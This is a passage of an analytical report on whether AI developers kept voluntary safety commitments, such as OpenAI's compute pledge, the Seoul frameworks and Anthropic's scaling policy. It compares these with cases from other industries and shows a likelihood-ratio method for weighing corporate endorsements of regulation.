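2. For each company and indicator, they collected documents that the company had published by the end of 2024.
3. Two researchers independently gave a 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if not.
4. The whole team settled disagreements, which arose in about a quarter of the 480 cases.

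| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children, empower safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
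| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer, and educate the public | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protect the files that contain a trained model | 23% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

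Watermarking received the top score partly because half the companies made no audio or images and got credit for a commitment that didn't apply to them. The eight companies that did make audio or images still averaged about 84%. Every company published its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

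Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because it counts Palantir's score as zero in one place and full marks in another, but the commitment ranks last with either average.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspect the commitments better fit what the first group already did. If so, a company may have scored high because the promises were easy for it to keep rather than because it changed its behavior to keep them.

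### What public documents can't show

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing the evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. The 23% is therefore good evidence that the public can't tell how secure the weights are, but only weak evidence that security is poor.

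The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and journalism, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research even though the press had reported by the end of 2024 that it left its best-known safety team short of computer chips. The researchers also gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

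Companies assessed themselves even more generously. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the program covered its AI systems.

To address these problems, Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments define what counts as fulfillment, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about it. Such a page makes a company's actions easier to check, but it doesn't prove that the company has done enough.

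### Scores and positions on regulation

The table shows the scores beside the companies' positions on three of the measures discussed earlier. xAI is missing because it didn't sign the White House commitments.

| Company | Score | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal preemption (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Anthropic | 80% | Sought amendments, then cautiously favorable | Opposed | Supported |
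| Google | 77% | Opposed unless amended | Supported | Association: opposed |
| Microsoft | 73% | None known | Backed a Senate framework | None known |
| Meta | 67% | Registered "concerns" and lobbied against it | Supported | Association: opposed |

The two companies that endorsed SB 315 have the two highest scores. This is only weak evidence that companies that keep their promises also support regulation, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so the endorsers would be the top two one time in ten by chance. The company with the best score also opposed another bill, SB 1047.

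The scores are also too close together to support a ranking. OpenAI and Meta are five indicators apart, while the two researchers initially disagreed about seven indicators per company on average. Even a real correlation would have an unflattering explanation, because companies score higher in the study for publishing documents, which SB 315 requires, so those with high scores had less to lose from the law.

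### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In the same month as the White House commitments, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote to this problem 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to the promised 20%. Managers set computing budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. Five of the six said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then lost his influence, and one said the problem had existed from the start.

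*The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, much of it on the oldest chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16* and calls the promise "massively broken". OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

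In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its 20% pledge and what share it was devoting to safety. Jason Kwon replied that the company would uphold the commitment over multiple years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. He added in the letter that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The original wording partly supports this reply, because OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the 20% was for aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described in the announcement as additional to its existing work to make current products safer. Counting all safety work toward the pledge therefore interprets it too broadly.

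The pledge also didn't make clear when the team would get the computing power. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect an equal share each year or most of it in the fourth year. The 20% applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledged amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then and doubled it every year, spreading 20 units evenly over four years would give alignment 5 units a year. That would be 5% of capacity at the start and about 0.6% three years later.

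On the most lenient reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, so the reported 1% to 2% doesn't prove a breach. Murati's remark is more damaging, because it would mean a senior executive thought the company couldn't keep the promise on any ordinary reading. The remark comes from a dispute with a colleague who left for Anthropic, so it deserves some caution.

OpenAI made the pledge when ChatGPT led its market and the announcement could help it attract researchers. Leike later called it "a pretty effective retention tool". By the spring of 2024, rivals were catching up, and OpenAI couldn't use the team's chips for products. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by promising more safety work as models became more powerful. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones, which is a defensible research strategy but not what the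 company had promised.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI and 15 other companies made new promises at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed a few days before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets companies change their approach as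 the science develops if they publish their reasons.

Several companies published frameworks in the week of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. By May 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Six months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not delivered one.

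METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the eight. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing that qualified. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so those two may have thought they had done enough. METR doesn't report the others' reasons.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks. The first three had little to do, because they had adopted such policies for their own reasons before the deadline. Publishing a document doesn't slow a company down, and competition didn't stop the other three from publishing theirs, even though the deadline fell three weeks after the release of R1 by DeepSeek, which had not signed the commitments.

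The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component of what they had promised, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low scores. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found much of the wording too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

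In Seoul, companies specifically promised to publish a framework but were vague about what it had to contain. Most of them published one. Their promise to stop is harder to assess, because it applies only when a company admits that a model has crossed a threshold the company itself defined.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Before Seoul, Anthropic had made a similar promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add protections against misuse and theft. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily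 pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic revised the policy several times in 2024 and 2025, then dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that some stricter measures, including a high standard of protection against the theft of model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

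The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. A separate roadmap sets public safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding but promises to grade itself on. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, which by July had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

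In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a restructuring and didn't use the word "pause". It gave three reasons:

- *Ambiguous thresholds.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
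- *Politics.* Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- *Requirements no company could meet alone.* The research organization RAND had judged that the highest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

One executive cited competition directly, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI at the time and had raised $30 billion that month. A pause would have put that progress at risk.

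Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic replies that it always planned to revise the policy as it learned more. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic accepted that employees had said this, but objected that they had never described the policy as depending on what rivals did. The critic argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had meant the policy to be conditional.

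The critic has the stronger argument. A right to revise a policy as the science improves is different from a right to drop its central promise because rivals made no such promise. Anthropic changed the policy openly, and before its models reached the levels whose requirements it thought it couldn't meet, which counts in favor of its honesty. But someone who relied on the promise to pause in 2023 would still have been let down, because competitive pressure was what the promise needed to withstand.

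The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. The clause that lets companies change their approach may permit this, since Anthropic published its reasons. If it does, any signatory can drop that commitment by publishing an explanation.

Other parts of the policy lasted. The 2023 version had described the third safety level in detail, and in May 2025 Anthropic adopted that level's safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It applied the safeguards to some models without being sure that those models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reports that the burden was reasonable. It had left the fourth level and above largely undefined, and a pause was most likely at those levels.

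### What made promises last

| Promise | Wording | When it fell due | Outside check | Cost when due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | Ambiguous | Over four years, with no interim targets | None | High | The team got far less than it expected. OpenAI says the pledge stands |
| Seoul frameworks | Clear on publishing, loose on content | February 2025 | Anyone could look for the document | Low | 12 of 20 companies published |
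| Anthropic's third-level safeguards | Detailed | When a model neared the threshold | Little | Reasonable, according to Anthropic | In use since May 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause | Left implicit | If safeguards fell behind | Little | Potentially very high | Dropped in February 2026 |

Whether companies kept a promise seems to depend most on how burdensome it was. The two more burdensome promises failed or remain in dispute, while companies largely kept the other two. Anthropic's policy offers the cleanest comparison, because the same company made both kinds of promise in the same document. But four promises are too few to separate the causes, especially since the more burdensome ones were also the vaguest. Companies also didn't always keep the less burdensome promises, since eight didn't publish a framework that met the Seoul promise.

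Those eight probably expected to lose little by missing the deadline. A purely self-interested company will keep a promise if doing so costs less than the reputational damage it expects from breaking it. That expected damage is the chance that outsiders can prove a breach, multiplied by the damage if they do. OpenAI's pledge was potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to *The New Yorker*. If keeping it cost $1 billion and a proven breach would have done $2 billion of damage, such a company would have kept it only if the chance of proof was above one half. There was no agreed way to calculate the 20%, so the chance was probably much lower.

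Precise wording, a deadline and an outside check all raise that chance. Precise wording leaves a company less room to argue about what it promised, a deadline stops it from saying it will deliver later, and an outside check reveals what its own documents leave out. As of May 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, were the most notable developers that had promised outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

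When a promise is easier to check, keeping it reveals less about a company's motives, because an insincere company also has reason to keep it. Anthropic will probably observe the 14-day wait because it is precise and currently easy to keep, and METR may be able to check it. Anthropic's costly refusal of the Pentagon's terms, in the same month that it dropped the pause, is better evidence of what it cares about.

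## What the cases share and how to weigh a new statement

AI companies mostly kept the voluntary promises that were inexpensive to keep. Their positions on binding rules show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. The table compares the three cases from older industries with the five from AI.

| Case | What the company stood to gain | Cost of the statement | Did private and public positions match? | What changed first | Did conduct follow? |
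|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris and FDA regulation | A protected lead, a better image, help in court | Low at first, higher as the bill neared passage | Partly. It left a main condition out of its public paper | Lawsuits, a costly settlement, poor polls | It backed the law until it passed, but a judge found that it still marketed to young people |
| DuPont and CFCs | A market for its substitutes | Moderate, because its main substitute wasn't ready | No known conflict | Evidence of ozone loss, the threat of US law | Yes, though it resisted limits on some substitutes |
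| ExxonMobil and a carbon tax | An alternative to other climate rules, more demand for natural gas | Almost nothing while the tax had no chance | Disputed. A lobbyist called the tax an "advocacy tool" | Cap-and-trade gained support in Congress | Mostly not. It declined to back actual bills |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on Illinois's audits | A law close to their existing practice | Low | Mostly unknown | Large states began to regulate | Unknown until audits begin in 2028 |
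| OpenAI on licenses and audits in 2023 | Public trust, perhaps protection from newcomers | Low, because licenses would cover future models | Disputed. It had privately asked the EU for lighter rules on GPT-3 | ChatGPT's success | Not in 2024 or 2025. It backed audits in 2026 |
| Anthropic's federal plan | Protection from a hostile government, fewer state rules | Low | Disputed. Critics found the private draft much weaker | The Pentagon dispute, talks in Congress on preemption | Too early to tell |
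| The call for a slowdown | Lower spending without losing ground to rivals | Almost nothing to agree, more to act | No private position is known | Faster AI progress, the Hugging Face hack | Little at first. Anthropic later delayed training |
| Voluntary commitments | Goodwill, recruits | Low when made | Disputed for OpenAI's pledge of computing power | Competition grew before the expensive promises failed | Mostly, for inexpensive promises |

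### Patterns and exceptions

Every company in the table had something to gain. A commercial benefit behind an endorsement is therefore very weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere companies nearly always have one too.

Most of the companies changed position after some other rule became more likely. Philip Morris feared a less friendly Congress, DuPont expected a US law, ExxonMobil faced cap-and-trade, and OpenAI said that large states were going to regulate anyway. The call for a slowdown doesn't fit this pattern well because it followed faster progress in AI and a serious incident, and neither does DuPont's March 1988 announcement, which came nine days after a scientific report.

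The private requests that outsiders have seen have usually been weaker than the company's public position. But outsiders don't see a fair sample. Suppose that only one private draft in ten is weaker than the company's public position, and that a weak draft is 20 times as likely to leak as any other. About two thirds of leaked drafts would then be weak. The bias is stronger for companies known for safety, because their weak drafts are bigger news. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) presented Anthropic's draft against its reputation for safety.

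Companies tended to act on their statements when it cost little or when a law was about to require it. DuPont is the main exception, because it committed to leaving a business before it had a proven replacement.

Eight cases can't establish any of these patterns. The cases are well known partly because the companies' motives were controversial, and all five of the AI ones involve OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Researchers have tested similar claims on much larger groups of companies in other industries.

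### Who joins a safety program

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade association, started a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

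In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with nonmembers. They used emissions reports that 3,606 chemical facilities filed with the EPA between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and classed any facility that emitted more as dirty for its type.

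Companies whose facilities were dirty for their type were more likely to be members, as were larger companies, better-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals. The companies that most needed a better reputation were the keenest to join, so a neighbor should have counted membership as evidence against a plant being clean, with a likelihood ratio below one.

Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers, but this result is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study is good evidence that joining didn't speed up a company's improvement,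 but weak evidence that joining slowed it.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole did fall by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, nonmembers began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plant operators check one another's safety. Earlier research had credited the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, who competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a federal regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

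Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later says that effective programs have both impartial checks and either pressure from outside groups or a threat of regulation. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly resemble the early version of Responsible Care, because each company sets its own targets and few have promised outside reviews.

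### Whether signing a statement predicts conduct

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large US companies. They committed to serving employees, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. Like a company's general statement of support for AI safety, this commitment had no legal force and was hard to test.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, used data from 2018 and 2020 to compare 141 listed companies whose executives had signed with 3,961 whose executives had not. Big companies break more rules partly because they do more, so a simple comparison would have been unfair to the signers. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the nonsigners that most resembled the signers, until the two groups had a similar average and spread in size, profitability,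 growth, debt and several other measures. They measured conduct with a database of federal penalties above $5,000.

| Measure | Signers compared with similar nonsigners |
|---|---|
| Chance of any violation | 21.2 percentage points higher |
| Chance of a labor violation | 14.3 points higher |
| Chance of an environmental violation | 10.8 points higher |
| Spending on lobbying | 4.4 times as much |
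| Change in the chance of a violation after signing | No significant difference |

The comparison covers only a short period after the signing, much of which was disrupted by the pandemic, though comparisons over wider periods gave similar results. Signers were also no more likely than others to have paid a major labor settlement or faced sanctions for securities violations. The study therefore gives little reason to think signers committed the most serious offenses more often.

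Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favorable conclusion about the same statement. They argue that signing is a credible, though fuzzy, signal because an executive who signs without meaning it is more likely to contradict the statement later and be publicly shamed. They found that signers' companies had better scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and that some of those scores improved further after 2019. These companies were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

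The two studies disagree mainly because they measure conduct differently. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signers scored well with rating agencies, but they point to evidence that such ratings reward companies for publishing more about themselves rather than for behaving better. The scores for the White House AI commitments have the same weakness. Penalties are also an imperfect measure, because a company that inspectors visit more often will collect more of them. The finding about Russia avoids both problems, but the difference was small. Together, the studies suggest that a general statement of values predicts what a company will publish better than it predicts whether the company will obey the law.

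### Companies that gain from their rivals' costs

In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard worked out when a company benefits from raising its rivals' costs, then looked for evidence of this in lobbying over the 2009 cap-and-trade bill.

In the model, two companies sell the same product, and the rule adds to the cost of every unit they make. If *a* is the highest price any customer would pay, *c* is the rule's cost per unit to the company and *d* is its cost per unit to the rival, the company's profit is:

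(*a* − 2*c* + *d*)² ÷ 9

The company gains from the rule only if *d* is more than twice *c*. For example, if *a* is 100, the company earns 1,111 without the rule. If the rule costs it 10 per unit, it earns 1,344 when the rival's cost is 30, but only 1,003 when the rival's cost is 15. A small advantage in complying is not enough, because the company loses more from its own added cost than it gains from the rival's.

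To test this, Kennard collected data on 8,216 listed US companies and counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. Kennard estimated rivals' costs from their locations, because companies in areas that depend on coal would have paid more to adjust. If its rivals' costs were one standard deviation above the average, a company was more likely to support the bill, by around 70% of the overall rate of support. The coal dependence of the company's own area made no clear difference.

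The result is only a correlation, and missing data reduced the samples in the main tests to 2,722 and 531 companies. Rivals' costs don't explain all support, since a company might have cheap, clean power because its managers cared about the climate. But the finding suggests that an observer should ask about rivals' costs as well as the company's own.

The formula also helps in judging the charge that AI companies want audits in order to hurt their rivals. The formula applies to costs that rise with output, but an annual audit costs a developer about the same however many customers it has. In this model, an audit would therefore lower both companies' profits without moving customers from one to the other. The charge is more plausible if a rule delays a rival's releases or costs so much that a small rival has to leave the market.

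Companies don't always know in advance which rules will help them. Xcel Energy, a utility in Colorado, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the standard burdened its main competitors, which ran older gas plants, far more than it burdened Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard. A developer that opposes an AI audit law today might similarly support it after a few years of compliance.

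Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, studied such changes in US climate policy from the 1990s to 2020. They call a company's support "strategic" if it yields to political pressure and "sincere" if the rule fits the company's commercial interests. They expect sincere support to last longer, because strategic support can disappear along with the pressure.

Automakers illustrate both kinds of support. In 2011 the main US companies accepted President Obama's fuel economy target of 54.5 miles per gallon. When the Trump administration tried to relax the target, General Motors backed the change, then reversed itself shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election. Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, which had more efficient fleets, worked with California to keep the target. But Hyundai and Nissan sided with the administration even though their fleets were the most efficient, perhaps because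 they feared trade sanctions. Political pressure can therefore outweigh a company's interest in a rule.

Vormedal and Meckling think ExxonMobil's later support for a carbon tax was partly sincere because of its natural gas business. They expect that support to fade once there is no coal left to replace, since gas would then be the dirtiest source of power. An observer can make a similar forecast about an AI company by asking what would make a rule it supports stop benefiting it.

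### The evidence that companies give regulators

A company's comments to regulators can contain evidence that others can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from US federal agencies. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and excluded attachments shorter than two pages.

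A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities, government bodies, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses but no more research. Companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations, which would be another reason not to judge a company by its own letters alone.

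About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but self-citation was common among other groups too. In that part of the analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and these 38 included universities and advocacy groups as well as businesses.

The results suggest that businesses don't overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also argue that companies that call for "evidence-based policymaking" should supply more evidence themselves. That is fair, but a count of citations doesn't show whether the sources support the argument. A developer may also provide evidence without citations by describing its own safety tests, which nobody else could run. Many of the businesses in the sample don't develop frontier models.

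Comments can also show which companies ask for something that their competitors don't. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analyzed the 10,068 responses to the Trump administration's request for input on its AI Action Plan. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort the rest. Technology companies mostly wanted light regulation, and few stressed safety. Anthropic was a notable exception. A request that most competitors avoid is better evidence than one they all make, particularly when the government seems unlikely to welcome it. But Anthropic markets itself as the safety-conscious developer, so its request may also have had some commercial value.

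### When the speaker profits from the claim

Someone looking for self-interest can make the opposite mistake and reject any claim that benefits the company making it. DuPont stood to make money from a treaty on CFCs, but CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. Philip Morris had a selfish reason to argue that existing law would force the FDA to ban cigarettes, but the Supreme Court agreed with its reading of the law.

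Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous enough to need outside testing. A company that would benefit from a testing requirement then warns that the model is dangerous. If the company would have issued the warning whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 30%. Critics who notice the motive often lower their estimate instead, which would be right only if the company were more likely to issue the warning when the model was safe.

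Responsible Care shows that a likelihood ratio below one is possible, but King and Lenox needed data on thousands of facilities to establish this. A critic who treats a company's warning as evidence against the danger needs comparable evidence that such companies warn more often when the danger is absent than when it is real.

Rejecting speakers who have a financial stake would also leave almost nobody to listen to, since many opponents of audit bills have one too. Developers know things about their own models that outsiders don't. When OpenAI told California that a model can do harm before its release, it had an interest in the resulting rules but also direct experience of the problem.

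A company's profit motive matters more for predicting its conduct than for judging its factual claims. An observer can often check a claim about danger by looking at test results, asking experts who disagree with the company, or having outsiders repeat the tests. Nobody can check today whether the company will still support a rule next year, so the observer has to predict that from its incentives and record.

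### An example with illustrative numbers

Suppose an observer wants to estimate the chance that, within a year, a developer will endorse a specific bill with binding rules that would make the company change how it trains or releases models. The endorsement counts only if it comes before legislators vote on the bill. The observer starts at even odds and then learns three things. The percentages below are invented to show the method.

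| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the company will back the rule | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% |
| It publicly endorses a mild bill | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| It makes a large donation to a group that favors regulation | 40% | 20% | 2 | 75% |
| It privately circulates a draft weaker than its public position | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |

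The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, then to 3, and then fall back to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The endorsement has little effect because most companies that would refuse a costly rule would still endorse a mild one. The private draft cancels the effect of the donation.

Suppose the company then repeats its endorsement in testimony, an opinion piece, a blog post and an interview. A company that has endorsed a bill once will probably repeat itself whatever it plans to do later. If the chance of each repetition is 95% for a company that will back the costly rule and 90% for one that won't, each repetition has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, and the final probability is 65%. An observer who treats all five statements as independent will instead multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and get 88%, which is 23 percentage points too high because it counts the same information several times.

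Different kinds of evidence can overlap as well. A company that has endorsed a mild bill may donate to a group that supports it as part of the same campaign. If an endorser that won't back the costly rule has a 30% chance of donating rather than 20%, the donation's likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. With a single endorsement, the final probability is then 50%, the same as the observer's starting probability.

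Critics can make the same mistake. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both relayed Politico's report on Anthropic's leaked draft. Someone who read all three articles and counted each as a separate weak draft would lower the estimate in the example from 75% to 27%, but one draft justifies lowering it only to 60%.

The starting probability matters at least as much as the evidence. Even odds are probably too generous for most developers, though they make the arithmetic easy. The report compared six large companies' positions on state bills, and only Anthropic is known to have backed the strict Massachusetts proposal. An observer who started from one in six and applied the likelihood ratios in the table would end at 23%.

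### Questions for an observer

An observer who doesn't want to assign numbers can still ask what the numbers stand for:

1. Would a company that didn't mean this have said it anyway?
2. How likely was the rule to pass when the company endorsed it?
3. What would the rule make the company do that it doesn't do already?
4. Would the rule cost its main rivals much more than it costs the company?
5. Which amendments has the company asked for, and what have its trade associations said?
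6. What would end the company's benefit from the rule, and how soon could that happen?
7. Is the statement new evidence, or does it repeat an earlier one?
8. Who could prove that the company had broken its word?

The second and third questions are usually the easiest to answer from public documents, and the answers are enough to identify many endorsements that require no sacrifice from the company.

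### Two forecasting questions

Writing down a forecast in advance stops an observer from reinterpreting a company's position once the result is known. Both questions below cover January 1 to December 31, 2027. Support counts only if the company endorses the bill by name and without conditions, in a letter, in testimony or on its website, before either chamber votes on final passage. Support "if amended" or from a trade association alone counts as no.

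**Will Anthropic endorse a federal bill that lets an official suspend a frontier model without prior court approval?** The FRONTIER Act would qualify if its sponsors reintroduced it in the new Congress with its current emergency power. The question is void if no qualifying bill receives a committee vote during the year. Anthropic's leaked draft required a judge's approval, and Amodei later defended court review, so a forecaster should probably start well below 50%. An endorsement would be strong evidence that the company will accept government power over its own models.

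**Will OpenAI endorse a state bill that requires outside evaluators to examine a developer's most capable models at least once a year?** An audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework doesn't count. The Massachusetts proposal would qualify if legislators reintroduced it with the same evaluation requirement. The question is void if no qualifying bill receives a committee vote during the year. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal in 2026, which suggests the answer will be no. It did endorse California's SB 813, which one report describes as requiring independent risk assessments, but only after the legislature had passed it. In 2027, an endorsement that came after passage would count as no.
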